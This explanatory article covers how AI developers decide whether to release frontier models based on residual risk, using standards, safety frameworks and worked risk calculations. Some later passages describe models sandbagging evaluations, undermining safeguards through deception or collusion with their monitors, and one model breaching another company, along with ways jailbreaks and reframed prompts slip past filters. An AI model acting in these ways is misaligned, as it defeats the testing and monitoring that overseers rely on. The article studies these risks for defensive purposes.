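# Release decisions based on residual risk: how AI developers decide to ship, ship with constraints or block

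## What is decided, and on what basis

An AI developer can base its decision to release a new model to the public on residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards planned for the release are in place. The developer estimates that risk, compares it with a limit written in advance, and then releases the model, releases it under stated conditions, or keeps it back. The method comes from product safety, and developers of the most capable models ("frontier" models) have adopted parts of it unevenly since 2023. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the industry's emerging practices often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it.

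In an invented example, a company must decide on Monday whether to release a newly trained model on Thursday, the launch date it has given its customers and the press. The test report has forty entries, and the only one that isn't clean concerns biological weapons. The product has a filter, a second program that checks each exchange and blocks answers that would help someone make a pathogen. Testers got a usable answer in 6 of 200 attempts with the filter on, and in 160 of 200 with it off.

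### The terms

Most of the vocabulary for that question already exists. *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a manual for people who write safety standards, published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In the meeting, the hazard is the model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen. That ability does no damage by itself, and a copy of the model on a disconnected computer has the same ability.

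Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. ISO/IEC divide the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm afterwards. For the imagined model, these are the number of people with bad intentions who have access, how often one of them gets a usable answer, and whether anything stops them later, such as failed laboratory work or a supplier who refuses an order. The test report covers only the second of these. Its figure of six in 200 describes the filter, and estimating the risk also requires the other two components and the severity of the harm.

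A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as the filter, refusal training, monitoring or limits on access. Unmitigated risk is the risk the release would carry with no safeguards, and the 160 successes out of 200 are part of that estimate. ISO/IEC defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented", and the 6 successes are part of the estimate of residual risk.

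Other standards define residual risk differently. ISO's general risk vocabulary, which the IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk* entry reproduces for the drilling industry, defines it as "risk remaining after risk treatment" and notes that it can contain unidentified risk. That note matters for AI because the imagined model's residual risk includes any attack that the testers didn't think of and that the report therefore doesn't cover.

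"Treatment" is also broader than "reduction". As Ziosi and colleagues explain, ISO 31000, the general management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and its treatments include transferring or accepting a risk. A developer that insured itself against lawsuits would have treated its own risk without reducing the danger to the public. The ISO/IEC sense fits release decisions better because they are about harm to other people.

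The *residual risk* entry (2013) in Electropedia, an electrotechnical vocabulary, distinguishes the risk left after the designer's protective measures from the risk left after the user has added theirs. An AI developer that sells access to other companies is in the designer's position. Only some of those customers will add their own filters, so the developer can count only on the measures it controls when it decides whether to release.

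An acceptance criterion is the written test that residual risk must pass before a release can go ahead. The corresponding ISO/IEC term is tolerable risk, the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some risk. The reference to society is awkward for AI because the developer usually writes its own criterion, and in doing so makes a claim about how much risk everyone else will accept.

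The last term is the risk acceptance authority, the person or body entitled to accept residual risk on the organisation's behalf. The Monday meeting could easily take place without one. The head of testing wrote the report and the head of product announced the date, but perhaps neither is entitled to accept the risk.

### Three rules and one bad result

Suppose the company ships on the planned date unless someone proves the model dangerous. The head of testing then has three days to show that six leaks in 200 tries would lead to real harm. She can't, because the proof would need an actual attacker, a working laboratory and a victim, so the model ships. Under this rule, a company that tests less is also more likely to ship on time, because anyone trying to prove danger has less evidence.

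A developer could instead use a checklist and ship the model when every item is ticked. One item might be "biological misuse: red-team exercise complete, report filed" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). The model passes that item once the report is filed, whatever the report found. A stricter list might require "no successful bypass", but then the model would fail even if the testers had got through only once in ten thousand tries. Checklists are good at catching tests that nobody ran, and an outsider can audit one in an afternoon, but they don't measure how much danger is left.

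Now suppose that the model ships only if its residual risk is below a limit fixed beforehand. Six months ago, the company wrote that a person who keeps trying for a weekend must have less than a one-in-five chance of getting a usable answer. (This is a stand-in for risk, since it leaves out how many people try and how bad the result would be. Real criteria take other forms.) If each try has a 3 percent chance of success and is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in fifty tries is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent, so the model fails the test. An attacker who learns from failure would have an even higher chance.

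As another safeguard, the engineers propose suspending any account at its fifth attempt. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent, so the model passes. But a user who opens a second account gets ten attempts, which raises the chance to about 26 percent, and the model fails again. The launch decision now depends on how hard it is to open a second account, which the company can find out.

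The three rules differ most when evidence is missing. Under the date-driven rule, an unfinished test counts in favour of release. Under a checklist, an unfinished test delays release, though a finished test with an alarming result may not. Under a risk limit, the developer cannot release the model because there is no risk estimate to compare with the limit.

A weakness of the third rule is that it depends entirely on the estimate. A team that badly wants to release on Thursday can find reasons to believe that second accounts are hard to open, and a figure under the limit may reassure people more than it should. No estimate includes the unidentified risk in the ISO note. But the people deciding are at least arguing about a question that has an answer, and the head of testing no longer has to prove a catastrophe. The rules can also be used together, with a checklist to make sure that the evidence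 for the estimate exists and the date kept as a plan.

### The chain of steps

A developer that works by the third rule goes through roughly these steps.

1. It writes a threat model, an account of who could do serious harm with the model and by what route. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the most common ones are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself.
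2. It runs capability tests, to find out whether the model can do what the threat model requires. Testers have to draw out the model's full ability, because a half-hearted attempt understates the hazard. Many developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards.
3. It chooses and builds safeguards. The ISO/IEC order of priority is inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, on the grounds that guards fail and people ignore instructions. For a language model that might mean leaving dangerous material out of the training data, then filters, then a usage policy.
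4. It estimates the residual risk by testing the safeguards as well as the model, which is where the 6 in 200 came from.
5. It compares the estimate with the acceptance criterion.
6. The risk acceptance authority decides: release, release with constraints, or block.
7. Someone records the decision, with the evidence and the name of whoever made it.
8. The developer reviews the decision when something changes, for instance when a user finds a new way past the filter.

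In the ISO/IEC procedure, if a risk is not tolerable, the designers repeat steps 3 to 5 until they have reduced it to a tolerable level. The Monday meeting went through that loop twice. The criterion also has to be set long before step 5. Ziosi and colleagues, following the ISO standards, put the setting of criteria in the planning stage, before any search for particular risks. A company that writes its limit after seeing the estimate can always set it just above that estimate. ISO/IEC also call for reviewing the tolerable level as technology and knowledge advance, particularly when a further reduction in risk becomes affordable.

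*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. Staff prepare a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how the company designed its protections and checked that they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the residual risk, and can recommend approval, more evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision, so the people who estimate the risk are, at least formally, separate from those who accept it. OpenAI also commits to reassessing the safeguards if new evidence emerges.

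### Safety frameworks

A developer publishes such a procedure in its safety framework, a policy on how it will identify and handle severe risks from its most capable models. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of every public version, still counts twelve in September 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's framework is at version 3.4 (July 2026), Google DeepMind's at 3.1 and Meta's at 2 (both April 2026). OpenAI's is at version 2 (April 2025), which the company is rewriting, according to an August report, *OpenAI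 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA still have their first editions, from February 2025.

Some frameworks leave out parts of the decision process. In METR's comparison, all twelve policies included safeguards for deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment; Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA had none. Seven included an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers with thresholds differ in how they define them, how often they test, and how much buffer they leave between a test result and the threshold. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, is more critical. Its reviewers say that even the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes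 lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority, which are what a release decision needs most.

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but the law now requires some of them. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same requirement emerging in other states, including New York and Illinois.

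A developer can still change its framework between one model and the next, including any limit it fixed beforehand. Zhu traced revisions at seven companies and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230, or 75 percent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Another 173 changes added new commitments. Where companies published accounts of their revisions, readers could not fully identify 64 percent of the material changes from those accounts alone. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person independently checked it, but the tilt towards weakening remained when any one company was excluded. California's law does not forbid such changes, but it requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

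## Estimating the risk that remains after safeguards

A developer can apply any framework's risk limit only to an estimate of the remaining risk, which has to combine the results of capability and safeguard tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in some detail what goes into the company's Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report.

### The two reports

An OpenAI Capabilities Report starts with "scalable evaluations", automated tests of skills used as proxies for a dangerous ability. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed a capability threshold. The biological tests cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. The advisory group weighs the scores along with any known weaknesses in the tests. It then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold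 or asks for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts or a laboratory study.

The testers try to give the model every advantage that an attacker could give it. They use its strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold (software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks). If OpenAI planned to publish the model's weights (its numerical parameters), the testers would also retrain the model, since anyone could then do so. The Capabilities Report therefore describes what the model can do without safeguards, like the 160 usable answers out of 200 in the Monday meeting.

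For the Safeguards Report, OpenAI staff list the plausible ways the release could lead to severe harm. They match each one to safeguards, then choose a measure of efficacy for each safeguard and a threshold it must meet. The report also assesses the residual risk and states any notable limitations of the evidence. For example, if a terrorist might seek help with a failed biological culture, OpenAI can claim that he won't get an answer, that monitors will catch him before he does unacceptable harm, or that people like him don't have access to the model. The framework gives examples of evidence for each claim.

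| Claim | Example safeguards | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't get the dangerous help | Refusal training; removing dangerous material from the training data | How often red-teamers succeed with given resources |
| Monitors catch misuse in time | Automated monitors; human investigators; bans | Share of harmful exchanges detected; time to close a known loophole; red-teamers' success at opening accounts unnoticed |
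| People with access won't misuse it | Identity checks; access for trusted customers only | Signs of abuse as OpenAI widens access in stages |

OpenAI separately considers harm that the model causes without a malicious user. To test the safeguards against it, red-teamers can train an agent to be as hostile as possible, or play one themselves, and measure how much of the harmful behaviour the monitors detect.

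The framework has no formula for combining these measurements into one figure; the advisory group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, goes slightly further. It says the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model, though its method for estimating the risk of public manipulation is still at an early stage. Where practicable, the company expresses these estimates as tiers of model capability, which cannot be multiplied by a filter's miss rate to calculate the remaining risk.

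### Testing the safeguarded model again

A simpler method would be to repeat the capability tests with the safeguards on and see whether the score drops. OpenAI used to do this, but in its 2025 framework it calls the approach "flawed" and replaces it with an assessment of each safeguard, without giving a reason.

Test questions can underestimate the risk that remains after safeguards, probably because examiners write them to learn whether the model knows something and don't disguise them as an attacker would. A safeguarded model that refuses every plain question may answer the same questions when someone presents them as dialogue for a novel. Its low score would then measure only how well it recognises plainly worded test questions.

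A low score also doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or withholds it. The difference matters because anyone who finds a way past the refusals can get all of the withheld knowledge. And asking single questions doesn't test safeguards such as account bans or human investigation, which work over days and across many exchanges.

The invented company's testers learned something about the filter from their 6 leaks in 200 attempts if they were actively trying to beat it, but very little if they pasted in the capability questions again.

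### From test results to events per year

A simple formula can connect the two reports:

added harm per year = serious attempts per year × added chance of success from the model × share of attempts that pass all safeguards

The "added chance" is the difference between an attacker's chance of success with the model and without it, so someone who would have succeeded anyway adds nothing. The formula counts harmful events. To estimate deaths or dollar losses, a developer has to multiply by the average damage per event. The developer also has to decide which events count, and a lower threshold gives the same model a higher event rate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

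The numbers in this example are invented. A company expects people to make 200 serious attempts a year at causing mass harm in some category. Without safeguards, its model would add 0.8 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success, which makes 200 × 0.008 = 1.6 added events a year. The company has a filter and a monitoring team, and its acceptance criterion is at most 0.02 added events a year, or one every fifty years.

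| Case | Attempts | Filter misses | Monitoring misses what beat the filter | Added events a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail independently | 200 | 5% | 20% | 0.016 | Release |
| Safeguards fail together | 200 | 5% | 80% | 0.064 | Fails the limit |
| Fail together, restricted access | 40 | 5% | 80% | 0.0128 | Release with constraints |
| Weak filter, restricted access | 40 | 50% | 80% | 0.128 | Block |

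If the filter misses 5 percent of attempts and the monitoring independently misses 20 percent, 1 percent get past both, and the model passes at 0.016. But if attempts that get past the filter also tend to get past the monitoring, so that the monitoring misses 80 percent of them, the rate rises to 0.064 and the model fails. The company can still release the model if it restricts access, for example to customers whose identity it has checked, and this cuts the attempts to 40. The rate then falls to 0.0128. If the filter instead misses half of all attempts, the rate is 0.128 even with restricted access, more than six times the limit, and the company has to hold the model back.

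An "attempt" means a whole project, which may involve hundreds of prompts, and confusing attempts with prompts can badly distort the estimate. If misses are independent, a filter that misses 5 percent of prompts would let at least one through in 92 percent of projects with fifty prompts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The 5 percent in the table must be the share of projects that get past the filter, which is much harder to measure.

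The restricted-access case also assumes that the 40 remaining attackers are no more capable than the 160 the company turns away. That may be wrong, because a group that can pass an identity check under a false name is probably better organised than one that can't.

### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

Multiplying 5 percent by 20 percent is correct only if the attempts that get past the filter are no harder for the monitor to spot than any others. This seems unlikely when the filter and the monitor are both language models trained on similar examples. A request in a rare language could get past both for the same reason.

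The formula should use the monitoring's miss rate among attempts that have already beaten the filter, which separate tests of the two safeguards don't measure. Those tests do set a ceiling, because the two safeguards together can't miss more than the filter misses alone. In the example, the ceiling is 5 percent of 1.6, or 0.08 events a year. If attempts that beat the filter are also more likely to evade monitoring, the true rate is between 0.016 and 0.08, and the company's limit of 0.02 is near the bottom of that range.

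To narrow the range, testers have to attack the whole system and count the attempts that get past both safeguards. This takes many attempts, because few reach the second safeguard. Out of 300 attempts, a filter with a 5 percent miss rate lets through 15. If monitoring then misses 12 of those 15, its measured miss rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 52 to 96 percent.

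OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. The company says it evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage from research to public release, which is the right thing to evaluate. After an OpenAI model breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also began setting teams of its strongest models to try to break out of its sealed training environment. Several attackers working on the whole system are more likely to find a weakness that its parts share than separate tests of each part are.

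Adding an identity check to a filter probably reduces the risk more than adding a second filter does, even if the second filter scores better in its own tests. The identity check doesn't depend on the prompt, so a clever prompt can't get past it.

The model itself could also make the safeguards fail together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists "undermining safeguards" among the abilities the company studies, and gives examples such as deception and collusion with the models meant to oversee it. If a model that has crossed a capability threshold has this ability, the argument for its safeguards has to hold even if the model uses it.

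### What a clean test result can show

Suppose testers make 300 attempts against the complete system and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1 percent, all 300 attempts would fail about one time in twenty, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1 percent. After n attempts with no successes, this bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts.

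For the invented company, an upper bound of 1 percent gives 1.6 × 0.01 = 0.016 events a year, just inside the limit. A single success in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent and the rate to 0.025, which is outside the limit. The launch decision can therefore depend on whether the company treats one success as a fluke.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what attackers will do, which is unrealistic. Testers mostly try techniques they already know, while attackers search for new ones, drop what fails, and copy what works from each other. Once somebody publishes a method that beats every safeguard, the pass rate jumps from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent and stays there until the developer fixes the flaw. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the hypothetical limit allows only about four and a half days of such exposure (0.02 ÷ 1.6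 × 365), even if the safeguards work perfectly the rest of the year.

Two measures in OpenAI's framework are more informative than a bare success rate. How often red-teamers succeed with given resources shows how much searching an attacker has to do, and the time taken to close a known loophole shows how long the attacker can use it. Neither fits easily into a formula with one fixed pass rate, so a developer would have to estimate how the rate changes over time.

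### When the capability result is too low

The 0.8 percentage points of added success, treated so far as a fact, would in practice come from capability tests, which can miss a lot. Failure to draw out everything the model can do is usually called under-elicitation. OpenAI regards any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" because scaffolds and prompting techniques keep improving after the test.

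If the estimate of a model's ability is a lower bound, the estimate of residual risk is too. In the restricted-access case, the release stays within the limit only if the added chance is below 1.25 percentage points (0.02 ÷ (40 × 0.04)). A new scaffold that made the model about 57 percent more useful to attackers would push the risk over the limit, even with the same model and safeguards.

Some models may also behave differently under test. A model that can recognise an evaluation could "sandbag", or do worse in the evaluation than in real use. In the loss-of-control section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the lowest tier already includes models that can tell they are being evaluated if someone prompts them, and that may underperform when instructed. Models in the tier above can reliably avoid detection across many kinds of evaluation, even when monitors read their written reasoning.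 Running more trials does not solve this problem, because 3,000 tests of a model that behaves better when tested are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging or, if it can't, to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored. The upper bound is the safer choice when testers suspect a problem they can't fix. However, someone still has to notice the problem, and testers need some results unaffected by sandbagging to estimate the bound.

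Uncertainty about ability can also count against the release. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, as it did in August 2026 for the cyber abilities of its Astra model, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also warns that doing badly on some tests may indicate that a model lacks an ability, but doing well on them doesn't necessarily mean it has that ability. In the formula, a "cannot rule out" result calls for a range of values for the added chance, with the top well above what the tests measured.

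### Published risk models

Several groups have tried to put real numbers into such calculations. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the work, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method. For each kind of attack, the team multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per success.

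Their model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms starts with a baseline without AI, in which ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year. To succeed, an attack has to get through nine steps, each with its own probability, such as 60 percent for breaking in, 50 percent for running code on the victim's system and 70 percent for gaining administrator rights. Multiplying all nine probabilities gives a 6.4 percent chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the annual damage is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million. As a check, the team scaled up the implied ransom income to all ransomware criminals. They got about $600 million, which is at least in the region of the $813 million that Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported for 2024.

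The team accounts for dependence between steps by asking for the chance that the attacker completes each step, given that they have completed the one before. A developer could do the same with a filter and a monitor.

To add AI, the researchers asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task in a hacking benchmark. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part, for the small-firm ransomware scenario only. The nine gave best guesses and plausible ranges, discussed them in a workshop, and then answered again. For all nine scenarios, the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five imaginary experts. A computer then drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them, over and over, to produce a distribution of annual damage (a Monte Carlo simulation). With the AI of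 October 2025, the imaginary experts' answers gave these results for small-firm ransomware:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.44% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Total damage per year | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. The $1 million difference between the $103 million and the baseline of $102 million doesn't measure how much risk AI adds, because the baseline is the product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. When the team compared averages, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one. The apparent falls in the other two are partly an artefact, because the language model's ranges were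 narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

The human experts expected much larger increases than the imaginary ones, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6 percent on average, but the language model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

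These figures leave out the effect of safeguards, so they aren't estimates of residual risk. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, because jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) still worked on frontier models when they wrote. They suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which is the last term in the formula above and the one a developer is best placed to measure. They also point out that someone deciding on a release would want to know the effect on total cyber risk, which can't be estimated from nine narrow scenarios.

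For biological weapons, researchers have even less data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) outlines a trigger, based on the same kind of simulation, that would go off if a model multiplied an attacker's chance of success by more than a preset factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. The increase would have to come from the stages that hold attackers back, since researchers no longer learn much from tests of the purely informational stages. But nobody has yet collected expert estimates for those bottleneck stages, so the trigger remains a specification for future use, and there is no real counterpart to the invented company's 0.8 percentage points.

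Other papers focus on severity. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a simple model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which harmful events occur at random at some average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The formula's result would serve as the rate. At the invented limit of 0.02 a year, the chance of at least one event in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent, but the expected harm also depends on whether such an event kills sixty people or sixty thousand. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years. Such estimates show rare disasters that an average can hide, but they concern AI in general, not the effect of releasing one model.

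### Are the numbers worth having?

Murray and colleagues argue that a developer who measures only capability can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. Publishing specific numbers also lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Two people at the invented company might agree on everything except whether monitoring misses 20 or 80 percent of what gets past the filter. They can then test the monitoring instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe".

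Developers can also update a numerical estimate as evidence comes in, and other people can check the calculation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) favours Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's estimate as a degree of belief and revise it with each new result. Suppose red-teamers expect 5 percent of attempts to get past the safeguards, and are about as confident as if they had already seen 2 successes in 40 attempts. If the next 300 attempts all fail, their estimate falls to 2 in 340, or about 0.6 percent. A colleague who doubts the initial estimate can substitute another and redo the calculation.

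One objection to these estimates is that they make guesswork look like measurement. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their method doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack, and they say it probably handles rare catastrophes poorly. Readers also can't tell from a figure like 0.0128 what choices produced it, including any that a team made because it wanted to launch. Ziosi and colleagues note that established risk-analysis methods are still used comparatively little on frontier AI, so developers have little past experience to judge an estimate against.

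A verbal judgement has most of these serious problems too. An advisory group that finds the risk "sufficiently" low has estimated how many people will try to cause harm, how much the model helps them and how often the safeguards fail, even if it never wrote the estimates down. Its uncertainty is just as wide but harder to see. The better response to false precision is to give a range with the number and check whether the decision would be the same across that range.

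Suppose the added chance of success in the invented example is as uncertain, in proportion, as the chance of success in the ransomware model, where the 95th percentile is about nine times the most likely value and the 5th percentile about a quarter of it. The blocked release, estimated at 0.128 events a year, would still exceed the limit at the low end, at about 0.035. The restricted release, estimated at 0.0128, would reach about 0.12 at the high end, close to the estimate for the blocked release. With evidence this weak, an estimate can give good grounds for holding a model back, but an estimate just under the limit is a weak reason to ship.

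## How acceptance criteria are written

When a risk estimate is just under the limit, the decision depends on how the limit is worded. "At most 0.02 added events a year" doesn't specify whether the best guess or the top of the estimated range has to meet the limit. Most real criteria are far less specific. Some are numbers of deaths per year, some describe what a model can do, and some are phrases such as "sufficiently minimize".

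### Limits on likelihood and severity

The most direct criterion states how much harm is acceptable and how often. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk threshold and gives examples from industries that have used such limits for decades.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
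| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | Accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss tunnels and fixed installations | Accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

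The British and Swiss limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI developer can't look up the right number. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country.

The number also depends on which risks it covers and over what period. The US aerospace industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A developer that kept a separate limit for each kind of attack would have to add them up to learn how much total risk it was accepting. Any developer would also have to choose a period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit the business year, but terrorists could take several years to develop a biological weapon, and the deaths would then fall outside the period.

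Aviation can work with such a strict limit because it has good accident statistics. Nobody can test-fly a new airliner for the three billion hours it would take to confirm a rate of one in a billion directly. Engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, and accident records later show roughly whether they were right. An AI developer has few past incidents to check its calculation against. Unlike the failure rate of an aircraft part, a filter's failure rate can also rise suddenly when attackers learn something new.

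AI developers have so far set thresholds for the severity of harm but not for its probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's threshold for misuse is over 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage caused by cyberterrorism or weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's definition of severe harm also includes casualty and dollar figures. Neither company states what probability of such an event it would accept, nor did the other ten companies in the comparison. Thresholds of this kind are consistent with accepting either a one-in-a-million or a one-in-ten chance of killing 200 people.

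### Capability thresholds with safeguards attached

Testers can measure a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate its risk, so developers mostly write their criteria in terms of ability. If a model reaches a described level of ability, it must have certain safeguards before the developer may proceed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

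| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
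| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

When a model reaches the High level in biological or cyber capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release, as well as protection against theft. High self-improvement capability requires only the protection against theft. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

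With such a criterion, the company can start building a filter once a model appears likely to cross the threshold, without first knowing how many terrorists there are. But the people judging the result still have to decide how much help to a novice is "meaningful". Panelists could reasonably disagree about a model that doubled a novice's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million.

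A framework can also set a threshold for halting development without specifying the safeguards that would allow it to resume. For every Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

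### Deriving the threshold from a risk limit

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues argued that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that harm was. They proposed using a risk limit to set capability thresholds. A company would choose the limit, model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards.

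Each year, the invented company expects 200 serious attempts and accepts at most 0.02 added events. With no safeguards, it can tolerate a model that adds 0.02 ÷ 200, or 0.01 percentage points, to each attempt's chance of success. If its safeguards let 4 percent of attempts through, it can tolerate 0.02 ÷ (200 × 0.04), or 0.25 percentage points. These two figures are its capability thresholds. A model above 0.01 points needs those safeguards, and a model above 0.25 points needs better ones or tighter access. The testers still have the much harder task of working out which test scores correspond to these thresholds.

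Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for defining limits in terms of risk. A limit in deaths or dollars applies to the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may track an ability that turns out not to matter. The same unit works for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company is less likely to accidentally be stricter about one than the other. A company that fixes its limit beforehand also can't decide how much risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. Finally, a risk limit leaves engineers free to find better safeguards, while a rule that names particular safeguards may lock in those available when it was written.

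Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Much of the relevant information is also split, because companies know their models while governments have intelligence on attackers. A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest asking different assessors about different stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring the material and releasing it, so that it is harder for any one person to skew the overall estimate. Critics also say that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to be responsible for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count, for instance large single events that no other company could have prevented.

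Somebody must also decide how much risk is worth taking, which involves putting a value on lives. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make this judgement implicitly whenever they release a model.

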